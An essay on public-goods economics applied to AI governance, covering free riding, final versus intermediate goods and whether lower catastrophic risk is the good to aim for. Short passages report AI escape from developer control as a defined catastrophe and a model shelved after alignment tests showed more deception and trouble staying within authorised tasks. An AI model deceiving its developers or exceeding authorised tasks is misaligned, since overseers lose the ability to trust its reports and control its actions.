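# Intermediate and Final Global Public Goods in AI Governance

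## What is a global public good, and why is too little of it supplied?

A global public good is a good whose benefits reach most of the world, are hard to withhold from anyone, and do not shrink as more people share them. A stable climate is the usual example, and the eradication of smallpox is another. In the past few years, researchers and diplomats have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, especially to preventing disasters that advanced AI systems might cause or help people cause. Economists call such an outcome a final public good, and a public good that helps produce it, such as a shared testing method, an intermediate public good.

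Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is only a proxy for capability, and a state department must review it every year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Other writers reserve "catastrophic"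 for much larger harms. A government AI safety or security institute is a state body whose technical staff test frontier models and study their risks.

The British one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model could finish the exercise until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A tester who allows too few tokens can therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability. Anyone who tests models can use that finding, and AISI loses nothing when they do.

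### Two properties and four kinds of good

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one user's benefit does not reduce another's. William Nordhaus gives the example of satellite positioning in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A hiker who uses the signal leaves it just as useful to someone looking for a restaurant. Bread is rival, since two people cannot eat the same slice. A public good is also non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practicably keep the benefit from those who do not pay. For example, once smallpox was eradicated, nobody could be excluded from the benefit.

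A good can have either property without the other, which gives four kinds of good.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: time on a cluster of AI chips | Common-pool good: the unspoiled questions in an AI test on the open web |
| Non-rival | Club good: reports of attacks on AI models that circulate only among member companies | Public good: a published finding about how to test models |

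The textbook example for the common-pool cell is an ocean fishery, which is open to anyone but can be exhausted. Test questions on the open web are also available to anyone, but each answer that enters training data lets models recall it instead of working it out, which makes the test a worse measure of ability for everyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) places computing power, research funding and specialist talent in the private cell, and observes that the knowledge these resources produce often has the character of a public good.

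Few real goods fit a cell perfectly. James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the pure definition highly restrictive, and Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, accepts goods that are only partly non-rival or non-excludable. People can also move a good from one cell to another. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, stress that whether a good is public is often a social choice rather than an innate property. AISI's finding about token budgets would have been a club good if the institute had sent it only to allied governments. States sometimes have a motive to restrict findings in this way. Blomquist and colleagues point out that techniques that make AI safer are often entangled with techniques that make it more capable, so sharing the first can mean sharing the second.

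The outcome is harder to fence off. A government can classify a test method, but if its efforts prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, its rivals escape the pandemic too. (A cyberattack on one country's power grid is a more local matter, and so is the benefit of preventing it.)

### How far the benefits reach

Economists call the area where people benefit from a good its spillover range. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) gives a fireworks display as an example of a local public good, national defence as a national one, and the metric system as a global one. Under the definitions in Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?*, NATO's collective defence is an international public good but neither a regional nor a global one, because it covers only North America and Europe. A global public good need not benefit everyone equally. The OECD's definition, which Ress (2013) collects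 with some two dozen others in *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods*, requires benefits to consumers all over the world but "not necessarily to the same extent".

Very few goods are global by nature. Inge Kaul and Ronald Mendoza, quoted by the Nautilus Institute, give the ozone layer as an example and regard most other global public goods as national public goods that open borders have linked. Much of AI safety fits that description. A few countries develop the most advanced models and people in many others use them, so how careful one country is affects people elsewhere.

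Some definitions of a global public good include more than the range of its benefits. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods, which France and Sweden set up, included the condition that individual countries acting alone for the most part "cannot or will not" deal adequately with the issue. This makes a claim about supply part of the definition, and that claim can be false of a good with worldwide benefits. For example, the United States runs the GPS satellites by itself, and people all over the world use them to navigate. A good's range determines who benefits from it, but not who can make it, who will make enough of it or who ought to pay for it.

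### Ten countries and a bill

Suppose that ten countries would each gain $3 billion from a safety measure that costs $10 billion. Together they would gain $30 billion, three times the cost. But a country that paid for the measure alone would spend $10 billion to gain $3 billion, so no country will pay for it alone.

The ten countries could split the bill, so that each pays 1, gains 3 and comes out 2 ahead. But if one country drops out and the other nine carry on, the dropout gains the full 3 without paying, while the nine still come out about 1.9 ahead each. Every country therefore has the same incentive to drop out. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding, and it can happen without malice, simply because each government correctly counts its own costs and benefits.

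The measure can still survive if some countries stop paying. Countries can keep leaving until four remain, each paying 2.5 and gaining 0.5 on balance. If one of those four left, the other three would drop the measure, because it costs 10 and they would gain only 9 between them. The country that left would then lose its own 0.5, so it has a reason to stay. The other six countries benefit without paying. However, every country would rather be one of those six, and while they all wait for four others to pay, no one funds the measure.

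A country's size also affects whether it will pay for the good. Suppose the world's total gain is still 30, but one large country gains 12 and the other nine gain 2 each. The large country will now pay the full cost of 10 and still be 2 ahead. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way, out of self-interest, but add that uncoordinated decisions by rival powers could also feed a race between them.

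The same logic applies to companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company benefits when its competitors improve their security but would rather avoid the expense itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies the argument to the data that developers use to make models safer, but adds that much depends on how safety affects what customers buy. A company whose customers will pay extra for a reliable product has a private reason to make one. That reason is probably weakest for rare and very large harms, because most of the victims would not be customers.

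### How much is enough?

The ten-country example is all or nothing, whereas most safety work comes in amounts. How much of a public good should there be? The standard answer carries the name of Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954, although Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had both reached it earlier. In words, keep supplying the good until the summed marginal benefits equal the marginal cost:

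$$MB_1(G) + MB_2(G) + \dots + MB_n(G) = MC(G)$$

Here *G* is the amount of the good, *MB* with a country's number is what one more unit is worth to that country, and *MC* is what one more unit costs. We add the benefits because all the countries use the same unit at once. A loaf of bread feeds only the household that buys it, so each household can compare its own benefit with the price without adding anyone else's.

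Suppose the ten countries buy their safety measure in steps that cost 10 each, and each country gains 3 from the first step, 2 from the second, 1 from the third and 0.5 from the fourth. The summed gains are 30, 20, 10 and 5. By Samuelson's condition, the world should stop after the third step, where the summed gain equals the cost. A country that considers only its own gains buys nothing, because even the first step costs 10 and gains it only 3.

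The shortfall is seldom total, because the first bit of effort usually costs little. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) calculates the gap in a simple model of carbon emissions, where the cost of cutting starts near zero and rises. Each country cuts until the next ton costs it as much as that ton's damage to the country itself, and ignores the damage to everyone else. With ten countries of equal size, each counts a tenth of the harm, and the world makes 10 percent of the efficient effort. With actual country sizes, the figure is about 12 percent. There is no reason to expect the same percentage for AI safety, whose costs and benefits change differently with effort, but the reason for the gap is the same. Sandler lists as a general finding for global public goods that the shortfall grows with the number of contributing countries.

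Samuelson's condition is also hard to apply. It requires knowing what the good is worth to each country, and asking countries will not reveal this if their answers determine how much they pay. In a passage quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), Samuelson wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" and pretend to care less about the good than they do. A second difficulty is that the efficient amount of a public good generally depends on how income is distributed. Bergstrom illustrates this with a two-person household and shows that it holds outside some special families of preferences. For countries, this means that the efficient amount of AI safety often cannot be calculated without specifying how wealth is distributed among them.

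### Why it is harder between states

If the ten countries were provinces of a single state, the problem would mostly go away. A parliament could vote for the measure, tax each province 1, and force any unwilling province to pay. Governments sometimes do this badly, but they have the power to do it.

Nobody can force governments to contribute to a global public good, because a country takes on international obligations only by consenting to them. Nordhaus calls this the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 treaty that established the sovereignty of states. International bodies, as Chin says, often lack the legal authority to tax or to enforce rules, and they deal with national governments, many of which struggle to provide public goods even at home. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows what can happen when participation is voluntary. Its original design covered 63 percent of the world's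 1990 emissions. But the United States withdrew in 2001, no middle-income or developing countries joined, and emissions grew fastest outside the treaty. By 2012 it covered barely a fifth of the world total.

Voluntary groups of countries still supply too little. In Nordhaus's model the only stable coalitions have two or three members, because a larger group sets a more demanding target, which gives each member more to gain by leaving. Ten identical countries form five pairs and make a fifth of the efficient effort. Nordhaus's remedy is a club that penalises outsiders. For climate, the penalty is a modest tariff on everything outsiders export to members. This works only where members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves.

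States sometimes manage to supply global public goods. Sandler counts the eradication of smallpox and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer among the successes. Some goods are easier to supply than others because of how national contributions combine.

AI faces two further obstacles. The first is secrecy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that a country can sign a safety agreement and carry on in classified programs or through private companies. Its partners may therefore not know whether it is free riding. The second is mistrust between the countries that matter most. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a widening "trust deficit", with export controls, technological blockades, and governments that put their own security ahead of common goods.

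*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues, however, that even competitors have an interest in collaborating on certain safety research and sharing certain safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. The argument is a good one for results that confer little competitive edge, because their owner loses almost nothing by sharing them. But someone still has to pay for producing them, and a country that expects to receive everyone else's results for free has less reason to pay for its own.

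## What makes a public good final or intermediate?

A safety standard or testing method is an intermediate good because people want it mainly because it might help to prevent a disaster. The safety it helps to produce is the final good. Economists draw the same distinction between private goods, such as the flour that a baker buys (intermediate) and the bread that a family buys (final).

Writers have defined "final" and "intermediate" public goods in slightly different ways, and the World Bank makes a similar-looking distinction but divides the goods differently.

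### Where the terms come from

The distinction between final and intermediate public goods appears in *Global Public Goods*, a book that Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern edited for the United Nations Development Programme in 1999. Stakeholder Forum, a sustainable development organisation, took the glossary of its paper for the 2002 Earth Summit from that book. The glossary defines final public goods as those "desired for consumption", such as clean air, healthy living conditions, efficient markets, or peace and security. Intermediate public goods are the public inputs to a final good, which can also have private inputs. For clean air or a stable climate, the glossary's examples are international agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and, within countries, regimes for sustainable energy or forest management.

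Under this definition, an input counts as an intermediate public good only if it is itself a public good. A forest ranger's working hours therefore do not count, even if the forest needs them. The definition also does not require an international body to supply an intermediate public good, since the forest regimes are national.

The World Health Organization's shorter version, which Ress reproduces, defines final public goods as "outcomes", such as the eradication of polio. Intermediate public goods "contribute to the provision of final public goods", such as the International Health Regulations, a set of rules meant to stop diseases from crossing borders. The regulations are already in force, but polio has not yet been eradicated. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Public Goods for Health* (2025) describes eradication as a good that will benefit every country "once achieved",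 and notes that smallpox is the only human disease eradicated so far.

*What is a global public good?* (2010), a guide in the magazine The Broker, lists controlled communicable diseases, peace and financial stability as final goods, and pharmaceutical knowledge and an international agreement on banking regulation as intermediate ones. The guide puts the distinction between final and intermediate under "production stage" and has a separate list for how countries' contributions add up. This separation is sensible because knowing that a treaty is an input is not enough to determine whether it needs every country's effort or only one's. Kaul (2008), in *Providing (Contested) Global Public Goods*, diagrams how a global public good is produced, with intermediate goods "like norms and standards" feeding into the final one alongside national public goods and the behaviour of households and firms.

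Todd Sandler's *On Financing Global and International Public Goods* (2001) instead classifies public goods by three dimensions that determine which institutions they need: whether their benefits are non-rival, whether anyone can withhold those benefits, and how separate contributions combine. Elsewhere Sandler works with spillover range and with subsidiarity, the principle that a task belongs at the lowest level able to do it adequately. The stage of production is not among his three dimensions, so the credit for distinguishing final from intermediate public goods should go to Kaul's group. David Long and Frances Woolley's *Global Public Goods: Critique of a UN Discourse* (2009) also cites the group's 1999 book for the distinction. One reason for doubt is that the book's glossary attributes its definitions to three reference works, one of them co-written by Sandler, without specifying which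 definition came from which work.

### Core and complementary activities

In its 2001 report *Global Development Finance*, the World Bank distinguished core activities, which "aim to produce international public goods", from complementary activities, which "prepare countries to consume" those goods and also create national public goods. The Bank sorted activities, whereas Kaul's group sorted goods, because it was working out what aid money pays for. Its core category covers both a disease outcome and the research behind it. The complementary category covers things like roads, institutions and policy reforms, which help a country benefit from what the core activities have produced.

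Morrissey, te Velde and Hewitt, in *Defining International Public Goods*, quote the Bank's definitions and then divide complementary activities into those that help a country contribute to producing a good and those that help people use it. Education can do either. If someone from a poor country studies in a rich one and then joins a global research institute, the education has helped to produce new knowledge. If the graduate instead goes home and helps the country apply existing knowledge, the education has helped people use knowledge.

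Separating gaps in production from gaps in use is an improvement because they harm different people. If a country fails to control its mosquitoes, malaria survives and can spread to its neighbours, so other governments have a selfish reason to help close this production gap. When a country has too few schools, its own people miss out on knowledge that everyone else still uses, and help from other governments may depend on generosity.

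The three schemes sort the same things differently, as their definitions show when we apply them to malaria.

| | Kaul, Grunberg and Stern | World Bank | Morrissey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without malaria | Final public good | The international public good itself | Core |
| Published research on malaria | Intermediate public good | Core | Core in one passage, complementary to production in another |
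| Mosquito control in one country | Intermediate public good with a limited range | Core, if the benefits cross the border | Complementary to production |
| Schools that teach people to use the research | Outside the pair | Complementary | Complementary to use |

The mosquito row reflects a real disagreement. The Bank counts work inside one country as core if the benefits spill over to others, while Morrissey and colleagues call the same work complementary. They also classify disease research inconsistently, as complementary when they go through the health sector and as core when they break down the costs of supplying a public good. They concede that many of their classifications are imprecise because one activity can contribute to several goods. They make matters worse with a second rule, that an international activity is complementary if a country can be excluded from it, which confuses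 what an activity is for with how public it is.

### Knowledge, vaccines and the Security Council

Knowledge is the hard case that the 1999 glossary itself raises. People want some knowledge for its own sake, and they want medical knowledge mostly so that somebody can make vaccines. The glossary concludes that a good can be final from one perspective and intermediate from another. A little algebra makes this more precise. Let *v* be what a country would pay for a piece of knowledge if it led to nothing else, and let Δ*G* be the extra amount of some final good that the knowledge produces. Then, for country *i*:

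$$\text{worth of the knowledge} = v_i + MB_i(G)\times\Delta G$$

As before, *MB* is what one more unit of the final good is worth to the country. Nearly all the value of a discovery about distant galaxies is in the first term. For a safety standard, *v* is zero, so all its value comes from the second term. A medical discovery can have both kinds of value. Suppose that ten countries would each pay $3 billion to lower some risk by one percentage point. A testing method that lowers it by a tenth of a point is worth $0.3 billion to each country and $3 billion in total. A method that does not lower the risk is worth nothing, even if everyone can download it for free.

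Anyone who adds the value of the method to the value of the lower risk therefore counts the same benefit twice. Δ*G* also depends on the other inputs, not only on the knowledge. Morrissey and colleagues cite the economist Scott Barrett's observation that many people in poor countries still die of measles, even though a simple and fairly cheap vaccine exists.

Vaccines are not public goods, because a dose given to one person can't be given to anyone else, and a clinic can refuse to give it. The glossary therefore calls a vaccine a private good, even though it is an input to the public good of "malaria controlled". Politicians often talk as if vaccines were public goods. Devex's *The return of global public goods* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the phrase "global public good" four times in less than five minutes at a launch event in April 2020. World leaders were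 using the phrase at the time to insist on equitable access to any COVID-19 vaccine they had helped to fund.

They were right under one definition. Kaul and Ronald Mendoza, in a 2003 chapter that P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods* excerpts at length, call a good public "de facto" if it is "nonexclusive and available for all to consume". A vaccine that governments give to everyone who wants it meets that description. But the definition does not account for a difference in cost. Sharing the formula with one more laboratory costs almost nothing, whereas protecting one more person takes another dose. It is clearer to say that the dose is a private good that governments may decide to hand out free, that the formula is a public good if nobody restricts it, and that the lower risk of infection is a public good in any case.

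An input is no less important for being private. Kaul even suggests relying more on private goods as inputs to global public goods, because they give people stronger reasons of their own to contribute.

Morrissey and colleagues class the UN Security Council as core for governance and complementary for security. Similarly, they class peacekeeping as core for regional security and complementary for global security, and international agricultural research centres as core for knowledge and complementary for the environment. I think the same good can have both labels because each label describes a relation, just as one woman can be both a mother and a daughter.

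Whether a good is intermediate depends on its place in a chain, and a good that belongs to several chains can have several places. Whether it is public depends on its benefits, not on its place in any chain. For example, *What is a global public good?* lists pharmaceutical knowledge as an intermediate global public good, and elsewhere lists patented knowledge among goods with restricted access. A patent on a drug changes how public the knowledge is, but not its place in the chain that leads to disease control.

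### Where does the chain end?

If a final good is whatever people want for its own sake, the usual examples may not qualify. Hardly anyone wants financial stability for itself; people want it because it helps them keep their jobs and savings. Kaul and Mendoza say that most public goods are "nothing 'good' in themselves" and deserve support only if they improve growth and people's well-being. Applied strictly, this definition would make almost every public good intermediate.

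The glossary avoids this problem by allowing more than one stopping point. It gives "malaria controlled" as the final good and then, "in more general terms", enhanced healthy living conditions. Long and Woolley give a reason to prefer the narrower description, arguing that a good looks more public the more abstractly we describe it. Everyone can have health without taking it from anyone else, but a surgeon cannot operate on two people at once. The stability of a whole financial system is also non-rival and non-excludable within that system by definition, so we learn nothing about it by calling it a public good.

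This criticism is fair for very general final goods but much weaker for specific ones. Health workers can count malaria cases to find out whether malaria is under control and whether a proposed input made any difference to the count. They couldn't do the same for "healthy living conditions" until someone had specified which conditions were meant. The end of the chain is therefore partly a choice, and a good choice is an outcome that people care about and that someone can check.

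### Is the category too loose?

Francisco Sagasti and Keith Bezanson made the best-known complaint about the wider concept in *Financing and Providing Global Public Goods* (2001), a study for the Swedish foreign ministry. They found people applying the term to "all types of global concerns, aspirations or desirable situations", and warned that it could soon become meaningless. One scholar had described the containment of communism during the Cold War as a global public good, which many people would reject. In *IFI's and IPG's* (2002), Kanbur had the same worry about aid agencies, some of which were presenting development in poor countries as an international public good. According to the Nautilus Institute, the International Task Force on Global Public Goods even defined such goods as "issues" that the international community broadly considers important. But an issue is not a good, and many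 important issues don't involve a public good.

This looseness affects estimates of how much aid goes to global public goods. Sagasti and Bezanson report a World Bank estimate for the mid-1990s, when official aid came to about $55 billion a year. About $5 billion of that went directly to global public goods, and another $11 billion to complementary activities. Global public goods therefore took 9 percent of aid, or 29 percent if complementary activities are counted. The difference mattered to poor countries, which feared that donors would pay for global goods out of money meant for development.

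The intermediate category can make this worse. Nearly everything helps to produce something else, so if inputs count as global public goods because their outcomes do, there is no obvious limit to what qualifies. Sagasti and Bezanson quote a statement from Banca Etica, an Italian bank, that the means to preserve the conditions for sustainable development are global public goods, whether their effects are local, national or global. They comment that on this view "there is little that would not be a global public good". Long and Woolley call the intermediate category a "sleight of hand". They argue that peace may be a global public good, but that peacekeeping missions are national or regional ones, and that calling them "intermediate" gives them the same status as peace.

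Long and Woolley are right about how people use the category, but the 1999 definition does not support that use. Under that definition, inputs may be private or public, but only the public ones count as intermediate global public goods. Taken literally, it requires that such a good help to produce a specific final good and that its own benefits be non-rival, hard to withhold and worldwide. A peacekeeping mission may meet the first requirement but not the second, because troops in one country cannot be in another at the same time. It is then a useful input, but not an intermediate *global* public good.

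Sagasti and Bezanson describe three views on what counts as a global public good in HIV treatment. The first includes only the knowledge of how to make drugs or vaccines. The second also includes the delivery of drugs to everyone who needs them. The third denies that the problem is global at all. The check for rivalry and excludability supports the first view, provided that nobody keeps the knowledge exclusive. A course of treatment fails the check because it is rival and a supplier can withhold it, although treating people may also reduce the spread of the disease, which is a public benefit. The check cannot settle whether the third view is right, because that depends on how far the harm from the disease reaches.

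Sagasti and Bezanson reach similar conclusions in other fields without using the distinction between final and intermediate goods, which they mention only as one of several ways to classify public goods. In finance, they think that agreed codes and shared information on capital flows might qualify, but that rescuing a particular country would not. In peace and security, they accept preventive diplomacy and information gathering but reject rebuilding a country after a war. Moon, Røttingen and Frenk, in *Global public goods for health*, count standards and guidelines as public goods even under the strict technical definition.

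Some cases are difficult even with a clear rule. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, pays only for the part of a conservation project that benefits the world and leaves others to pay for the part that benefits the host country. These parts can be hard to separate, as when a forest both shelters rare species and supplies a nearby town with water. In 2001, after ten years of practice, the fund was still refining its method for telling them apart.

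An input can also pass the check and still benefit some countries far more than others. Kanbur argues that when countries' actions affect one another, the mechanism that coordinates them is itself an international public good. But each possible mechanism divides the gains differently. If nearly all the gains go to rich countries, he says, the result may be closer to a cartel than to a public good. A shared standard for AI could have the same problem if a few countries wrote it to suit their own companies.

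## What is the final good in AI governance, and do the inputs produce it?

A shared AI standard counts as an intermediate good only if it helps produce a final good, and people who write about AI governance disagree about what that good is. Some want a lower risk of disaster. Others want a better scientific understanding of AI, or AI services that reach poor countries as well as rich ones.

In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues tried to sort out these aims by naming a "core universal good" for each policy area and listing separately the tools and resources that help to supply it. In climate policy, the core good is a stable environment, and an agreement to cut emissions is a tool. For peace, the core good is global stability, and the tools include arms control treaties and peacekeeping forces. This is close to the distinction between final and intermediate public goods, except that a tool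 need not be public. Technical standards and governance frameworks can be excludable or rival even when the safety they help to produce is neither.

### Seven framings

Blomquist and colleagues list seven candidates for the core good in AI. They took four from international statements, and participants in a December 2024 workshop suggested the last three.

| Framing | Core universal good | Some of the tools |
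|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Safe and controllable AI systems | Safety assessments, verification protocols, emergency response |
| Scientific understanding | Shared knowledge of AI's capabilities and risks | Research networks, open science platforms |
| Governance capabilities | Effective systems for governing AI | Policy coordination, governance standards |
| Development infrastructure | Equitable capacity to develop AI | Capacity-building networks, shared resources |
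| Human agency | Human autonomy and dignity | Human oversight, protection of rights |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective expertise in AI safety | Collaborative research tools, collections of best practice |
| Beneficial AI systems | AI systems that serve humanity's interests | Public-interest development, benefit sharing |

Several of these core goods look like inputs to the others. An effective system for governing AI, for example, is mostly a means of keeping AI safe or protecting people's autonomy. Blomquist and colleagues allow that knowledge may belong among the tools. They also list verification twice, as something people need access to and as a tool. They offered the list to prompt discussion and did not choose among the goods, so it is best read as a summary of what people mean when they call something in AI a public good.

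### What four statements treat as the good

Four groups published statements on AI and global public goods between July and September 2024, and they did not all mean the same thing.

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) names safety itself as the good. It came from a September meeting in Venice of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks. The statement aims to avert catastrophes that could follow from malicious use or a loss of human control. To do this, it proposes emergency agreements between states, a duty on developers to show that powerful models are safe before deploying them, and funding for independent research. Blomquist and colleagues read the statement as treating safety protocols themselves as the global public goods, but its title and opening better fit the reading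 that the good is safety.

Later that month, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Bengio, Nelson and colleagues, 2024). The signatories used the phrase "global public good" only once, to describe AI itself, in a promise to develop beneficial systems that would help with goals such as health and education. Blomquist and colleagues take the good the signatories meant to be scientific knowledge, which matches the declaration's title. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, took part in the Venice meeting and co-sponsored the declaration, so he put his name to both the meeting's and the declaration's use of the phrase within a month.

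The United Nations advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in the same month. In the summary, its members described pooled scientific knowledge as a public good. Blomquist and colleagues read the whole report as treating standards and institutional capacity as public goods too.

The earliest of the four was a Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report treated the ability to govern AI as the good, with safety as one component alongside reliability and fairness. Other speakers in Shanghai have applied the term "public good" to different things. At a forum that Concordia AI (2024) hosted during the conference, Wei Kai, who directs a Chinese AI research institute, argued that third-party testers provide a public good because they reduce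 the cost of safety for industry. A year later, China's premier, Li Qiang, said that AI should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

### Why the choice matters

The UN body proposed an international scientific panel that would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, along with quarterly digests and special reports on new dangers. Publishing sound reports that people understand is enough if the final good is shared understanding. But if the final good is lower risk, somebody with power over a dangerous model also has to read the report, decide to act on it and choose an action that works.

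The choice of final good can reverse a decision. A developer who lets anyone download a powerful model supplies some of the final good to the whole world if that good is AI itself. But if the good is lower risk, the developer may reduce its supply, because nobody can take the model back from a person who misuses it.

Even for people who regard AI itself as the good, making it free to download is not enough. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what an AI system would need to be certified as a digital public good, a label for open software, data and standards that help development. No AI system had earned the label. In a foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, explains that "open" describes a system's licence, whereas "public good" describes who benefits from it. Many people lack the computers, data and expertise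 to run a model that is free to download. In another foreword, Asian Development Bank officials add that requiring full openness could create risks of misuse.

Lower catastrophic risk is a better candidate for the final good than knowledge or governance, because those two are valuable mostly for the harm they help prevent. It does not cover everything people want from AI. A farmer who needs a crop-disease app also has a legitimate claim, but the app is not a pure public good, because a supplier can withhold it from people who do not pay.

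### Is lower catastrophic risk really a public good?

For harms such as a model escaping its developer's control and spreading across the internet, lower risk is about as close to a pure public good as any real good. If safety work halves this risk, people in every connected country are safer, and one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's. The developer also has no practical way to withhold the benefit from people who did not pay for the work.

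Protection from the consequences can be much more exclusive. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Those testers can presumably use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and this protection is a club good. The restriction also keeps the abilities away from criminals, which benefits everyone who relies on a computer.

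Preventing a disaster can be mainly a local or national good, even when the disaster is large. Under California's definition, an incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage can be catastrophic even if all the damage is in one city. A national government has good reason to pay to prevent such an incident.

Suppose a safety measure removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The measure is worth $10 billion a year, but a country that would bear a tenth of the losses counts only $1 billion of that, so it will refuse to pay $2 billion for the measure. The same country will pay $2 billion for a measure that is worth less overall, one that removes a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a $30 billion failure in its own electricity grid, because it gets the entire benefit of $3 billion a year.

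Many of the harms that AI already causes are local. A biased hiring system mostly hurts the people who apply for those jobs, and a hospital's unreliable software mostly hurts its own patients. Blomquist and colleagues observe that many safety problems appear first at the local or regional level, and that national responses can later help other countries. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for example, the United States improved safety at home before its lessons contributed to international standards. Local and global problems are harder to separate for AI than for reactors, because hospitals in fifty countries may be using the same model. A fault in the model would harm each hospital's own patients, but all fifty countries would benefit if the developer corrected it.

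Governments differ in how much they value lower risk. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a government may worry less about AI accidents than about a rival's AI capabilities. Governments of poorer countries may fear that safety requirements will delay technology they need for economic growth. These governments would still benefit from lower risk, but they may not think it is worth what they would have to give up.

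### A probability that nobody observes

The risk of an AI catastrophe is a probability, so nobody can count it as health workers count malaria cases. Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about how large the risk is.

Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe before that record was ten times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

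$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^n = 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 254$$

Gathering enough evidence from the record would take about 254 years even if the risk stayed constant, and AI changes too quickly for it to do so. Even after decades, the record might therefore not be enough to distinguish an institution that cut the risk by nine-tenths from one that achieved nothing.

Institutions count governance activity because the final good is harder to measure. The UN body charted the number of AI standards from three major groups of standards organisations, which rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by June 2024. Each new standard adds to this count whether or not it makes any model safer. The body also counted how many countries had joined seven international AI initiatives, and found that 7 had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. It warned that the standards organisations have no common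 language and that terms such as "safety" and "fairness" lack agreed definitions.

The Venice scientists wanted developers to estimate the risk more directly. They wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model" and asked for a safety case, which they defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, prints a slightly different version, in which the developer must show that the design achieves a low probability of harm. A safety case would at least estimate the risk itself. But engineers in older fields can often base theirs on long records of how parts fail, and a new kind of AI model has no such record, so its safety case would have to rely on tests and on judgement about what the tests had missed.

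### From a test to a safer world

A test reduces risk only through what people do with the result. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of dangerous models, developers act on half of the failures, and their action prevents the harm half of the time. Then:

$$\text{share of harm prevented} = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2$$

A perfect test would raise the share prevented from 20 to 25 percent, while the original test would prevent 40 percent if developers acted on every failure. If they never acted, even a perfect test would prevent nothing. The real numbers are unknown, but in this example a research institute that spent its whole budget on a better test would be neglecting the step where improvement could prevent more.

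OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some of the clearest public evidence that developers do sometimes act. In a post about Astra's development, OpenAI said it had paused some frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face. It then held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It also delayed Astra's release for more safety testing after finding the model's cyber capabilities could reach the level it calls "critical". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

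OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the successor. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

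A count of tests would not show that a bad result led OpenAI not to release GPT-6.1. It is harder to say how much that decision reduced the risk, because nobody knows what the model would have done in the hands of millions of users. It may have done no serious harm. Holding it back would also achieve little if OpenAI did not use the time to correct the faults. The tests were OpenAI's own, so the input that led to the decision was private.

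The benefit also depends on what other developers do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI's rival Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may well have been right. But when one company holds back a dangerous model and another releases an equally dangerous one, the first company's restraint does the world little good.

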